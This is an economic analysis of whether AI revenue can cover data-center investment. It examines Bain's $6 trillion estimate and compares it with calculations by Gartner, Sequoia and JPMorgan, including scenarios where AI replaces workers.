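Bain acknowledges in the chapter, according to 金融界, that new products have to fill a gap of about $3 trillion, which Talking Points Memo notes is about half of the $6 trillion. Subtracting $1.5 trillion for existing uses, the middle of Bain's range, and about $1.45 trillion for the three markets Bain has sized leaves just over $3 trillion. Kobie therefore slightly overstates the uncertainty in describing the whole $4 trillion as coming from "as yet unknown applications", since Bain can name about a third of it.

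Bain gets the $3 trillion by subtraction, so it depends on the cost of data centers and not on how much new products such as drugs or batteries could earn. If capex ran at 35% of revenue instead of 25%, the required revenue would fall to $4.3 trillion, and new products would have to bring in only about $1.3 trillion.

### Search advertising

Bain estimates that chatbot advertising could bring in between 45% and 90% of what Google now earns from search ads. Much of that money would probably come from Google. If someone asks ChatGPT instead of Google which running shoes to buy, and a shoe company moves a $2 ad from Google to ChatGPT, OpenAI gains the $2 that Google loses. Bain would count this as new AI revenue, but the companies that pay for data centers would have no more money in total, because Google was already spending its search profits on data centers. If Google keeps the ad and shows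 it beside an AI answer, the $2 stays with Google.

Some of the revenue could be new. A chatbot often has more information about what a customer wants than a search engine does, so its ads might sell for more, and advertisers could pay for them by spending less on television. Talking Points Memo, which sells ads itself, calls Bain's hopes for search and advertising "highly LOL". Even if half of Bain's range is new money, that is $50 billion to $100 billion, less than 2% of the $6 trillion.

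### Vehicles and industrial automation

Bain separately expects AI to add nearly $70 billion to industrial automation over five years, an increase of about 22%, according to InvestmentNews' *AI set to dominate industrial automation revenues by 2030, Bain says*. That implies a sector of about $320 billion today. If Bain's $400 billion estimate includes this $70 billion, self-driving vehicles and drones would have to supply the other $330 billion.

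At $1 a mile, $330 billion would pay for 330 billion miles of driving, about a tenth of all the driving in the United States. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, set a target of a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026, which would bring in about $1 billion a year at $20 a ride. Other robotaxi operators, self-driving trucks and driving software for private cars add to that, but the market would still have to grow perhaps a hundredfold in five years.

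Very little of a robotaxi fare goes to data centers, either. The fare has to cover the car, electricity, cleaning, repairs and insurance, and most of the computing needed to drive happens in the car. Bain's 25% rule implies that $400 billion of revenue from autonomous machines supports $100 billion of spending on AI infrastructure. If operators spent a tenth of their revenue on data center computing, data center owners would receive only $40 billion, before paying their own running costs.

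### Simulations and robots

Bain calls the largest market it estimated "physical AI". It includes digital twins, detailed computer models of real machines or factories that engineers can use to test changes before making them. It also includes robots that can work in places less orderly than an assembly line, in jobs from manufacturing to surgery.

The $900 billion is the estimated saving from a 10% cut in research and manufacturing costs in industries such as cars, electronics, chips, aerospace and defense. 金融界 says the saving would come from higher yields, meaning that fewer products fail inspection, and from getting new factories to full production sooner. For a 10% cut to be worth $900 billion, those industries must spend $9 trillion a year on research and manufacturing. A total that large probably counts some costs twice, such as the chips that carmakers buy.

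AI suppliers would also collect only part of the $900 billion, because it is a saving for manufacturers. If suppliers captured between a third and a half, which seems generous in a competitive market, their revenue would rise by $300 billion to $450 billion. David Crawford, Bain's technology chairman, says AI needs trillions in revenue "beyond productivity gains", but the largest new market whose size Bain can estimate is a productivity gain in factories.

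Today's sales are much smaller. Factories spend $17 billion a year on industrial robots, and Ansys, one of the biggest makers of simulation software, had revenue of about $2.5 billion in 2024. Bain wrote in 2025 that most humanoid robot deployments were at an early stage and relied heavily on human supervision. Its case for future demand is stronger, because working-age populations in some advanced economies could shrink by up to 25%, and factories there will need substitutes for workers they can't hire.

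The $900 billion and the $400 billion may also partly overlap. A robot that keeps a car plant running through the night is industrial automation, but it also cuts manufacturing costs.

The three markets with size estimates would bring in about $750 billion to $950 billion if we count half of the search revenue, all of the $400 billion and a third to half of the factory savings. New products would then have to earn $3.6 trillion to $3.8 trillion instead of $3 trillion.

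### Products that do not exist yet

Bain's examples of new products are drugs for rare diseases that are too expensive to develop today, mental health support at any hour, materials for better batteries and chips, and research that AI carries out by itself in fields from neuroscience to fusion energy. These could all be very valuable, but earning $3 trillion a year from them by 2031 would be hard, since that is nearly twice what the world spends on medicines.

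Five years is too short for drugs, because a new drug typically takes about ten years to get from discovery to patients, with clinical trials taking up most of that time. AI might find a promising molecule in weeks, but a company that found one in 2027 would probably still be testing it in people in 2031. New battery materials are also slow to reach the market, because manufacturers have to learn to make them cheaply and reliably.

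Mental health support could grow faster because it needs no factory, although in some countries a product that claims to treat illness would need a regulator's approval. But many people already talk to ordinary chatbots about their problems. Bain already counts their subscriptions in the $200 billion to $400 billion it expects from consumers, so only spending beyond those subscriptions would be new revenue.

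Using AI for research is the most promising of these sources, because laboratories would pay for the computing as they used it, years before any discovery reached the market. The world spends just under $3 trillion a year on research and development. If a quarter of that went to AI, suppliers would collect about $700 billion a year, and possibly more if cheaper research led companies to do much more of it. The $700 billion is less than a quarter of the revenue Bain says must come from new products, and some of it would replace researchers' pay.

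As with robotaxis, most of what customers pay for a new product would not go to AI suppliers. Drugmakers spend roughly a fifth of their revenue on research. Even if half of that went to AI, suppliers would receive about a tenth of drug sales, or $300 billion of the $3 trillion that Bain includes in full in its sum.

### The precedent of the internet and smartphones

The remaining $4.2 trillion might come from businesses nobody can name yet, since nobody could have listed in advance the businesses that earlier technologies made possible. Talking Points Memo makes this point about the internet in 1995, and it also applies to the iPhone in 2007. Few people looking at the first iPhone would have predicted that strangers would use it to sell each other rides. A forecast that counted only the uses people could name at the time would have been far too low, and the same is probably true of AI.

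This is a good reason not to assume unknown products will earn nothing. It doesn't support a figure of $3 trillion, because the same argument could be made if the gap were $300 billion or $30 trillion. It also doesn't support a date of 2031, since many of the internet's biggest businesses took well over a decade to become large.

Cloud computing is one precedent for how large a new technology business can become. Amazon began selling it in 2006, and twenty years later the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google together bring in about $440 billion a year, a good part of it already from AI. By Bain's estimate, new products would have to bring in nearly seven times as much within five years. 金融界 quotes Crawford as saying that the industry needs a wave of innovation far larger than the one that the mobile internet and cloud computing set off.

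AI has grown faster than cloud computing did. The McKinsey Global Institute calculates that semiconductors, cloud services and AI software have together added $500 billion of revenue since 2022. To reach $3 trillion in five years, new products would have to add $500 billion about every ten months. The institute's total includes chips sold to cloud companies, which are part of the cost the new revenue is supposed to cover.

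Investors haven't yet put much value on a wave of new applications, at least among the companies in Bain's comparison. The market value of hardware and chip companies rose 24% a year from 2020 to 2026, according to 金融界, while software companies' value rose 6%. Over the six years, hardware companies more than tripled in value and software companies gained about 40%. If the comparison covers only listed companies, it misses OpenAI and Anthropic, which have created much of the value in AI software.

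### Adding 1% to world growth

Crawford says funding the buildout sustainably would require adding about 1% to the world economy's annual growth rate. Crawford must mean one percentage point, from 3% to 4%, because a 1% relative increase, from 3% to 3.03%, would be trivial. 金融界 also interprets the figure as a percentage point.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts world output at roughly $125 trillion in 2026. Growth of 4% instead of 3% for five years would add about $7 trillion to output in 2031:

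$125 trillion × (1.04⁵ − 1.03⁵) ≈ $7.2 trillion

Adding $6 trillion would require growth to rise by a little over 0.8 points, which rounds to Crawford's figure. But that figure restates the $6 trillion as a growth rate, so it isn't independent support for it. Adding only the $4.2 trillion that Bain can't find in existing uses would require a rise of about 0.6 points.

Crawford's "require" is too strong. AI revenue could reach $6 trillion without extra growth if customers paid for AI by spending less on other things, such as ordinary software or staff. That would shift income from other businesses and workers to AI companies, which is presumably why Crawford specifies funding the buildout "sustainably".

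In another respect, one point is too low, because it assumes that AI suppliers collect every dollar of the extra output. If customers kept half of the benefit, AI would have to add $12 trillion to output in 2031, and growth would have to rise by about 1.7 points. World growth exceeded 4% a year between 2004 and 2007, when China and other developing countries were catching up quickly, so an extra point of growth has happened before. But AI would have to start adding it almost at once, because each year of ordinary growth increases the extra growth needed in the remaining years.

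### The $4.7 trillion profit study

Bain also estimated in September 2026 that AI puts $4.7 trillion of business profits at stake by 2035. This figure measures something different from the $4.2 trillion gap, though the two are close enough to be easy to confuse. Bain splits the $4.7 trillion into three parts, which add up to slightly less because of rounding.

| Source of the change | Profits | What happens |
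| --- | --- | --- |
| Productivity | $1.1 trillion | Companies keep some of what AI saves them |
| Innovation | $2.2 trillion | Old and new companies earn profits from new products |
| Market share | $1.3 trillion | Existing profits move from some companies to others |

The $1.3 trillion is profit that moves from one company to another. If one insurer uses AI to win customers from a rival, its profits rise and the rival's fall, but the two may sell as much insurance as before. An AI supplier gets only what the insurers pay for the software. CIO Dive combines this part with innovation as "$3.5 trillion in profit changes", which blurs the difference between creating profit and taking it from a competitor. The study's summary in *AI Will Shift $4.7 Trillion in Profits* (Toner, 2026) distinguishes the two: "Profits will be created, won, and lost in every sector."

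The $1.1 trillion from productivity is new profit, which companies can earn by cutting costs without selling more. Only the $2.2 trillion from innovation normally comes with new sales. Drugmakers, carmakers and other companies that use AI would make most of those sales, and the suppliers would again receive a fraction of the revenue.

A better comparison is with the profits of AI suppliers. Bain puts $1.5 trillion of the total in a group of industries it calls "Technology Foundation", which includes cloud computing, data centers, chips and AI models. An AI industry with $6 trillion of revenue would earn $1.5 trillion if it kept 25% as profit, so Bain's two September estimates are roughly compatible. But the $1.5 trillion also covers phones, PCs and energy, and Bain allows until 2035 to reach it. If the profit study is right, AI revenue of $6 trillion seems more plausible in the mid-2030s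 than in 2031.

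## Whether replacing workers could supply the revenue

Bain looks for the missing revenue in new products and markets. Selling AI that could do whole jobs wouldn't require a new market, because employers already pay for the work. According to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mechanize Aims for ‘Automation of All Work’*, Tamay Besiroglu, a founder of the startup Mechanize, added up all the wages in the world to put the company's potential market at roughly $60 trillion a year. The $6 trillion is about a tenth of that.

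Official statistics give a similar total. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, found in 2024 that workers receive 52.3% of world income, according to Gulf News' *Workers see dramatic fall in share of global income*. Its measure covers wages, benefits, employers' social contributions and the part of self-employed people's earnings that pays for their work, as Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) explains. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output at $126.3 trillion in 2026 and $158.4 trillion in 2031. If the workers' share holds, labor income will be about $66 trillion in 2026 and $83 trillion in 2031. Bain's $4.2 trillion gap is 5% of the 2031 figure, and the full $6 trillion is 7%.

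Much of that income goes to farmers, nurses, builders and other people whose work software can't do alone. *The biggest bet in history*, an essay on the Canary Institute's blog, estimates that AI could help with work that earns Americans $8.46 trillion a year, or 59% of the country's wage bill. The estimate leaves out most physical work and work with regulatory barriers. The share is surely lower in poorer countries, but even at 40% worldwide, such work would earn $33 trillion in 2031, about eight times the gap.

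Some of this revenue is already in Bain's estimate for existing uses. When a company replaces call center staff with AI, for example, the payment counts as customer service revenue, so it can't also help fill the $4.2 trillion gap.

### The 250 million jobs

TechRadar published an alarming version of the argument on 15 October 2026, eleven days after its article on Bain. The full headline of *AI has a $2.5 trillion problem* (Collins, 2026) adds that "replacing 250 million jobs is the only way to solve it". Both numbers match an analysis that Marin Ivezic had published three weeks earlier on PostQuantum.com, a site mostly about quantum computing and security, so the article is almost certainly based on it. Blake (2026) credits Ivezic by name in *AI Revenue Target Equals 250 Million Jobs*.

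*Paying for AI Data Centers Takes 250M Jobs. US Has 159M* (Ivezic, 2026) gives $2.5 trillion as the revenue AI companies would need every year to justify today's spending. TechRadar instead says that AI infrastructure has cost $1.5 trillion so far and that "earning that back" might require replacing 250 million jobs, which confuses the cost of past construction with a yearly revenue requirement. If a third of revenue is left after running costs, recovering $1.5 trillion of equipment spending over five years with a 10% return would take only about $1.2 trillion of revenue a year. Ivezic's figure makes more sense as the revenue needed to keep building. Under Bain's 25% rule, it would support capex of $625 billion a year, not far below the $780 billion that the hyperscalers may spend in 2026.

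Blake equates the $2.5 trillion with 250 million jobs paying $100,000 each, but those jobs would pay $25 trillion. The missing step is the share of the savings that AI suppliers keep. Ivezic gives a range of 25 million to 250 million jobs and says the number depends on that share. The calculation is probably:

jobs replaced = yearly revenue ÷ (yearly pay per job × share of the pay that suppliers keep)

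Suppliers would have to replace 25 million jobs if they kept all of each $100,000 salary, or 250 million if they kept a tenth. The headline's 250 million is the high end of Ivezic's range, and TechRadar added the words "the only way". AI can also earn money by making workers more productive or by doing work that nobody does now.

The table applies the same formula to Bain's gap.

| Share of saved pay that suppliers keep | Jobs needed for $2.5 trillion, at $100,000 each | Pay that AI must replace to earn $4.2 trillion | As a share of world labor income in 2031 |
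| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 25 million | $4.2 trillion | 5% |
| One third | 75 million | $12.6 trillion | 15% |
| 10% | 250 million | $42 trillion | 51% |
| 5% | 500 million | $84 trillion | 101% |

AI companies sell to the whole world, so the comparison with 159 million American jobs, which both Ivezic and Blake make, is weaker than it looks. The assumed salary of $100,000 is a bigger problem. The entire American wage bill is about $14 trillion by the Canary Institute's figures. Even if AI replaced every American worker, about $11 trillion of the $25 trillion in wages would have to come from other countries, where far fewer jobs pay $100,000. At $50,000 a job, suppliers that kept a tenth of the wages would have to replace 500 million workers.

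### What AI can do now

AI has quickly become better at paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

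A freelance project is easier to hand over to AI than a job is, because it comes with a written brief and ends with something the client can inspect. An employee also has to notice problems nobody mentioned, deal with colleagues and remember what happened last year. A 41% success rate on projects therefore doesn't mean that AI could replace 41% of freelancers, let alone 41% of office workers.

Even so, it may be enough to change how companies buy this work. Suppose a company has 100 projects that would cost $1,000 each from a freelancer. It pays $50 for an AI agent to try each one and $150 for a person to check the result. If 41 pass, the company hires freelancers for the other 59 and spends $79,000 in total instead of $100,000. At the 2.5% success rate of a year earlier, it would have spent $117,500. In this example, AI saves money only if more than 20% of the projects pass.

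In this example, freelancers lose $41,000 of work, but the AI supplier receives only $5,000. The company spends a large part of the saving on checking and keeps most of the rest.

AI is not always cheaper than people. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that an Nvidia executive had said AI cost more than employees, and quoted Uber's technology chief saying that the AI budget he had planned was "blown away already". Such spending shows that AI suppliers can earn a lot without replacing anyone. But an employer has little reason to replace a worker with something more expensive unless it does more or better work.

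### When AI could replace whole jobs

Forecasters disagree by more than a decade about when AI could replace workers. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Later that month, in a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

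The two forecasts are about different events. AI could become able to do nearly every task years before companies hand those tasks over, and Erdil's date is for the later stage. Filling Bain's gap would also require much less than full automation. If suppliers kept a third of the pay they replaced, AI would have to take over work worth 15% of world labor income by 2031. That could happen well before Erdil's date, though it would have to start soon.

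If the AI Futures Project is right about AI's abilities, companies would have three or four years to reorganize before 2031. That is little time for large employers, since only a quarter of American businesses use AI today. They would have to redesign processes, settle who is liable for mistakes and, in many countries, negotiate layoffs. New companies could avoid most of this by never hiring the staff, but they would need time to win customers from established firms.

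Some jobs may also survive because automating them isn't worth the computing power. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, describes a paper that reaches this conclusion even for AGI (AI with the full range of human abilities). This weakens the case for a $60 trillion market more than it hurts data center owners. If computing power is limited, they would sell it for the most valuable work first and might earn a lot from a small share of jobs.

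### What suppliers could charge

*From Here to Eternity*, published in the newsletter corpwaters, argues that replacing workers is the only payoff large enough to justify AI spending. It says that software that only makes a worker faster soon becomes a cheap commodity, while software that replaces the worker saves the company a salary of about $70,000.

But the salary is only the most an employer would pay. Suppose an AI can do a $70,000 job with $3,000 of computing a year. If only one supplier has such an AI, it could charge $60,000, and the employer would still save $10,000. A second supplier with an equally good AI could take the customer by offering $40,000, and the first could respond with $30,000. Each gains by undercutting the other as long as the price is above $3,000, so they might end up near $5,000. The worker still loses a $70,000 job, but AI revenue is $5,000 instead of $60,000.

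AI that replaces workers can become a commodity just as easily as AI that assists them, if several companies sell it. If AI companies earned $60,000 for each job replaced, AI would have to replace 70 million jobs to bring in $4.2 trillion. At $5,000 a job, it would have to replace 840 million, which is most of the office workers in the world.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make this more likely. *The biggest bet in history* says they cost a twentieth as much as the leading models and are about eight months behind them. If the leading model costs $20,000 a year for a given job, an open-weight model would cost $1,000. An employer would pay the other $19,000 only for work that the cheaper model can't do well, and many jobs don't keep getting harder. Once an open-weight model can process insurance claims reliably, a better model would add little. The economist Storm (2026)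 already counted a developing price war among the signs that the AI boom had peaked in April 2026.

History suggests that suppliers keep a small share of the benefits their products create. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* points out that farm machinery replaced most of the work that people did in the 18th century, yet the owners of the companies that made it did not capture most of the income. *The biggest bet in history* cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators captured about 2.2% of the benefits of their innovations in the United States between 1948 and 2001. The essay assumes that AI suppliers keep a third of wage savings, which it calls generous. It calculates that the hyperscalers need about $670 billion a year after operating costs, so AI would have to save American employers about $2 trillion a year in wages, or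 24% of the pay for work it can help with.

The 2.2% figure is too low for estimating AI revenue, because Nordhaus measured only the extra profit that innovators earned, while revenue also has to cover chips, electricity and staff. If computing makes up a large part of the price, suppliers could collect 10% or 20% of the saved pay and still make hardly any extra profit. Collecting a third of the saved pay looks possible only where one or two developers stay well ahead of their competitors.

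Cheap models hurt developers more than they hurt data center owners. Open-weight models need chips too, so a cloud company can rent out its chips no matter who developed the model. If computing is scarce and $3,000 of it can do $70,000 of work, employers will bid up the rent, and data center owners could earn far more than their costs. But spending $1.5 trillion a year on new capacity would tend to end the scarcity, which is a problem for Bain's calculation.

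High prices would also reduce the amount of work worth giving to AI. McKinsey estimated in October 2026 that cost-effective use of AI on selected work tasks could be worth $2.52 trillion a year, according to EconoTimes' *McKinsey Models $850 Billion Cut to AI Work Value Under Higher Costs* (2026). With AI costs 30% higher, the estimate fell to $1.67 trillion. McKinsey's $2.52 trillion measures value to the economy and is unrelated to Ivezic's $2.5 trillion, which is the revenue suppliers would need.

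Low prices help suppliers by attracting customers who could never afford a human worker. A small shop that can't pay $70,000 for an accountant might pay $5,000 for an AI one. Such sales would add revenue without anyone losing a job. This market could be large, but its size is as hard to estimate as that of Bain's unknown products.

### Whether displaced workers would buy less

A common objection is that AI would destroy its own market, because people who lose their jobs stop buying things. The blog Red Sovereign estimates that displacing 10 million white-collar workers, each earning $85,000, would cost the economy $750 billion to $1 trillion of spending a year. Businesses would then cut more staff, and spending would fall again.

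That estimate counts almost all of the workers' pay as lost spending. It leaves out unemployment benefits, savings, new jobs and what happens to the money employers save. If an insurer replaces 100 clerks who cost $7 million a year with AI that costs $1 million, the remaining $6 million goes to customers as lower premiums, to shareholders as profit or to the government as tax. Total spending falls only to the extent that these groups spend less of the money than the clerks did.

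Wealthy shareholders would probably spend less at first, since they save more of their income than clerks do. If many companies replaced staff within a year or two, spending could fall faster than governments and central banks could make up for it. AI suppliers would then lose revenue too, because most of their customers are businesses that need customers of their own. This objection is much weaker over a decade.

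In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend even full automation on similar grounds. They expect wages to collapse, possibly below what people need to survive, but argue that most people would be vastly better off because people also earn income from investments. That argument works for total demand, since somebody would own the output and could spend the proceeds. It is less convincing for the many people who own little or nothing, whose living standards would depend on government payments or other people's generosity.

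### If the revenue came from replacing workers

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, includes a "substantial" scenario in which GDP rises by 8% by 2030 and employment in cognitive work falls by 4%. If the same happened worldwide, the gain in output would be about $12.7 trillion, based on the IMF's projection for 2031. AI suppliers could fill Bain's gap by collecting a third of that gain, but a tenth would bring in only $1.3 trillion.

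In the "extreme" scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP grows 15% a year, and the share of income that goes to workers falls from 60% to 45%. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. If the world economy is the size the IMF projects, a 15-percentage-point fall in workers' share would move about $24 trillion a year from workers to owners of capital. AI suppliers would need less than a fifth of that to earn $4.2 trillion.

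So the build-out could pay for itself, and more easily if AI took over more of people's work. Investors would consider that a success, but many others would see the lost jobs as a harm, and data centers would create few jobs to replace them. Blake cites the economist Paul Krugman's point that $8 billion invested outside AI could support more than 10,000 jobs, compared with roughly 100 in a data center.

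The unemployment could also limit the revenue. Governments get much of their income from taxes on wages, so they would have less money just as more people needed benefits. They might respond by taxing AI, restricting layoffs or reserving some work for people. Any of these could slow the replacement of workers or take a share of the savings.

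## Other calculations of the gap between AI spending and revenue

Several other firms have estimated how much revenue AI must generate to justify its data centers. Their figures range from $650 billion a year to Bain's $6 trillion. Much of that range comes from analysts applying different rules.

- Bain compares revenue with spending in the same year. At its 25% ratio, the companies need $400 billion of revenue a year.
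- Gartner (2026) adds up the revenue that owners need over a whole period to recover their money and earn a set return. At the ratio in its October 2026 study, the companies need about $600 billion over the five years, or $120 billion a year.
- David Cahn, a partner at a venture capital firm, starts in Sequoia's *AI’s $600B Question* from the chips that companies buy, adds the other costs of running them and doubles the total to allow for a profit margin. If each year's $100 billion covers all those costs, each year's purchases must bring in $200 billion over their life.

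The rules also differ in whose revenue they count. Bain counts everything the AI industry earns, Cahn counts the sales of companies that use the computing, and Gartner counts only what data center owners receive. Owners receive only part of what customers pay, so Gartner's requirement is harder to meet than it looks.

### Gartner's $8.5 trillion

Gartner calculates that data center owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 and will receive at most $3.6 trillion, which leaves a gap of $4.9 trillion. Will Sommer, Mark McDonald and John Lovelock (Dina, 2026, *AI infrastructure spending*) wrote the underlying study, *Prepare for AI Market Consolidation* (Hart, 2026, *AI Infrastructure Faces $3.5T Impairment by 2030*). They expect spending of nearly $1 trillion in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030. The $8.5 trillion has to cover that spending, its financing costs and a 12%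 return on the capital, which Gartner assumes is the least investors will accept.

Gartner's $8.5 trillion is a total for about five years, or roughly $1.7 trillion a year, while Bain's $6 trillion is for 2031 alone.

The $3.6 trillion is also much less than Gartner expects customers to pay for AI. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) reports that Gartner expects revenue from AI software, services and consumer products to reach $4.4 trillion by 2030, and no more than 30% of revenue to count against the capital invested. These figures are consistent with the $3.6 trillion if the $4.4 trillion is revenue for 2030 alone. Gartner's figures for AI software and services in 2026 add up to just over $1 trillion. Steady growth from that amount to $4.4 trillion in 2030 gives a five-year total of about $12 trillion, and 30% of that is $3.6 trillion. If the $4.4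 trillion were a total for several years, 30% of it would be only $1.3 trillion.

On this reading, Gartner isn't especially pessimistic about sales. Its $4.4 trillion is more than twice the revenue Bain expects from existing uses a year later, although Gartner's figure includes consulting and integration work, which pays for few chips. The gap between spending and revenue arises because most of the money goes to companies that sell AI products and advice but own no data centers.

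Gartner's deadline is severe because the $8.5 trillion is more than the entire $7 trillion of spending. Owners would have to recover even the cost of chips bought in 2030 by the end of that year, when those chips would still have years of use left. An alternative calculation could assume that spending rises evenly from $1 trillion in 2026 to $1.8 trillion in 2030, and that all equipment starts earning a year after purchase and lasts five years. To be on course for a 12% return, owners would then need $3.3 trillion after running costs by the end of 2030. If running costs take 40% of revenue, they would need about $5.5 trillion in revenue. They would still fall short, but by $1.9 trillion instead of $4.9 trillion.

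The choice of a 12% return makes much less difference. Equipment that lasts five years must bring in 26.4% of its cost each year at a 10% return and 27.7% at 12%. Gartner may count interest twice, because it adds financing costs to a return on invested capital, which normally already includes what lenders earn. Its list of what the revenue must cover also leaves out electricity and staff. If the calculation omits them too, including them would raise the required revenue considerably.

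Gartner expects owners to earn their 12% return eventually. Gibson (2026), in *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment*, reports that this will happen at the end of 2032 at the earliest if spending continues on its current path. The $4.9 trillion is therefore a shortfall at a particular date, and some of the missing revenue may come later.

### The owners Gartner thinks most exposed

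Gartner says the hyperscalers' varied businesses could plausibly sustain AI investment for years. It is more worried about neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out computing built for AI, because they need returns soon to keep operating. It predicts that more than 80% of them will stop operating independently by 2030, which could mean being acquired or going bankrupt.

Gartner cites its forecast for rented AI computing, which grows from $66 billion in 2027 to $174 billion in 2030. At a steady growth rate, the four-year total would be about $460 billion, far less than the $6 trillion of spending. Sommer says this is too little for most providers to recover their investment before new chips replace today's.

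That forecast looks too low, or it leaves out much of what AI developers pay. OpenAI appears to pay Microsoft about $40 billion a year already, and Anthropic's computing probably costs about $33 billion. Together, that is more than Gartner expects all customers to spend in 2027. Neoclouds may well be in danger because they have few other sources of income, but Gartner's rental forecast is weak support for a failure rate as high as 80%.

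### Sequoia's $600 billion question

Cahn first asked "Where is all the revenue?" in September 2023, when the answer was that AI needed $200 billion. By mid-2024 it was $600 billion. The calculation has three steps:

1. Take Nvidia's expected yearly chip sales, which must have been about $150 billion.
2. Double them to $300 billion, because chips are half the cost of a data center once energy, buildings and backup generators are included.
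3. Double that to $600 billion, so that companies buying the computing can earn a 50% gross margin.

Cahn then subtracted about $100 billion for revenue that AI might plausibly earn, which left a gap of $500 billion. His assumptions, which he called generous, included $10 billion a year in AI revenue for each of Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta, when OpenAI's revenue was $3.4 billion.

Revenue was well below the requirement at first. Dubach puts direct AI revenue in 2025 at $40 billion to $60 billion, about half of what Cahn had allowed for. Cahn's outlook for 2026, published by Sequoia, also put AI revenue at tens of billions a year. Customers now pay roughly $250 billion a year, about 40% of the $600 billion. One year's chips must earn the $600 billion over their whole life, so the chips bought in 2024 still have some time to earn it. But the revenue is now spread across those chips and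 the far larger purchases made since.

Cahn was right about the missing revenue, but so far the price of computing has held up better than he expected. He thought competition would push rental prices down toward the cost of running the chips, and he warned that buyers were overestimating how well Nvidia's H100 would hold its value. Companies still pay well to rent H100s in 2026. Chips had become easy to get by the time he wrote, but he predicted another shortage later in 2024, when Nvidia's next chip, the B100, was due.

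The required revenue has also kept growing. In July 2026, Cahn put AI infrastructure spending in 2026 at $1.5 trillion and the revenue needed to match it at about $3 trillion, according to a Chinese report on his update, 中财网's *AI需赚3万亿美元回本 科技巨头现金流压力大* (2026). Bain's spending figure is the same, but for 2031. Cahn's figure is also 50% higher than Gartner's estimate for 2026, perhaps because his method includes energy and other running costs.

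The 2024 rule gives a much lower answer. Nvidia's data center revenue was $89.0 billion in the quarter to late July 2026, according to Software Strategies Blog. Multiplying that by four for a full year and then doubling it twice gives $1.4 trillion. Nvidia's sales now reflect less of the buildout because companies buy more chips from other suppliers and pay more for memory, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The lower figure is still more than five times what customers pay.

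### JPMorgan's $650 billion a year

In November 2025 JPMorgan estimated that a 10% return on its modeled AI investments through 2030 would take about $650 billion of annual revenue "into perpetuity", as quoted by Tom's Hardware. AI may actually reach that target. Bloomberg's *AI’s $5 Trillion Cost Needs Every Debt Market, JPMorgan Says* (2025) describes the analysis, by strategists under Tarek Hamid, as mainly a study of how companies would borrow the money for the investments. The bank's fund management arm, J.P. Morgan Asset Management, repeated the figure in January 2026, along with its equivalent of $35 a month from every iPhone user. But it described the return as one on "current AI investments", which makes the revenue target sound more immediate than it was.

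AI revenue would have to grow only about 26% a year from its present level to reach $650 billion by the end of 2030. That would be far slower than its recent growth, and Bain expects existing uses alone to bring in at least $1.2 trillion in 2031.

JPMorgan's figure of $650 billion a year looks too low if it means sales. A 10% return on $5 trillion is $500 billion a year, which leaves $150 billion for electricity, staff and new chips. If 60% of the money buys chips and servers that last five years and the rest buys buildings and power equipment that last 20, replacements alone would cost about $700 billion a year. Recovering the investment with a 10% return would take about $1 trillion a year before running costs. The figure makes more sense as income left after those costs, in which case the sales needed would be several times larger.

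### Estimates that find the spending justified

By June 2026 JPMorgan had raised its estimate of AI capex through 2030 to $5.5 trillion and was describing the investment as increasingly profitable. *What bubble?* (Estrada, 2026) gives the reasons: the hyperscalers are making money, their operating cash flow (the cash from their businesses before capex) should pass $900 billion by 2027, and lenders are willing to finance data centers. The bank also notes that investors sometimes add $25 million to a company's market value for every $15 million it spends on capacity.

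However, JPMorgan expects the same companies' capex to exceed $1.1 trillion in 2027, so they would have to find about $200 billion elsewhere. Their cash flow also comes largely from advertising, retail and ordinary software, so it shows that they can afford the data centers but not that the data centers are profitable. The rise in market value reflects investors' expectations, which a revenue test is supposed to check.

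UBS's *AI outlook remains positive despite tech weakness* made a similar argument in November 2025. It forecast yearly AI capex of $1.3 trillion by 2030 and said most big technology companies' cash flows more than covered their spending, so selling bonds was more a choice than a need. That was a reasonable description at the time, but Epoch AI has since found that the five hyperscalers' operating cash flow is growing about 23% a year and their capex about 70%. On those trends, capex overtook cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle is already past that point, while Microsoft would not reach it until 2028.

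Epoch AI also found that all five companies remain profitable, and increasingly so, because depreciation still lags behind their spending. The banks that point to profits and the critics who point to shrinking cash can therefore both be right about the same company.

Other optimists look at demand. The asset manager Janus Henderson (2026) concluded in August, from the hyperscalers' latest results, that a lack of computing capacity limits their growth more than a lack of customers does. In *顶尖风投a16z*, 董 reports that three people at the venture capital firm a16z contrast AI with the "dark fiber" of the internet boom, cable that companies laid on speculation and left unused. Martin Casado, one of the three, says that buyers now commit to nearly every AI chip before it is made and that suppliers have already sold key components through 2028. The three were announcing a fund that invests in AI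 infrastructure, so they have a financial interest in strong demand.

Advance orders are good evidence that new chips won't sit idle at first, but weaker evidence that the chips will pay for themselves, because the buyers are mostly cloud companies and AI developers that still need customers of their own. Shortages can also end quickly. Chips were scarcest in late 2023, and by mid-2024 Cahn found that almost anyone could get them. BriefGlance's *AI Capex Surge Expected to Continue as Hyperscalers Spend $700B in 2026* describes a report by the lender CoBank that cites similar evidence from suppliers' sales guidance, along with strong returns on capital.

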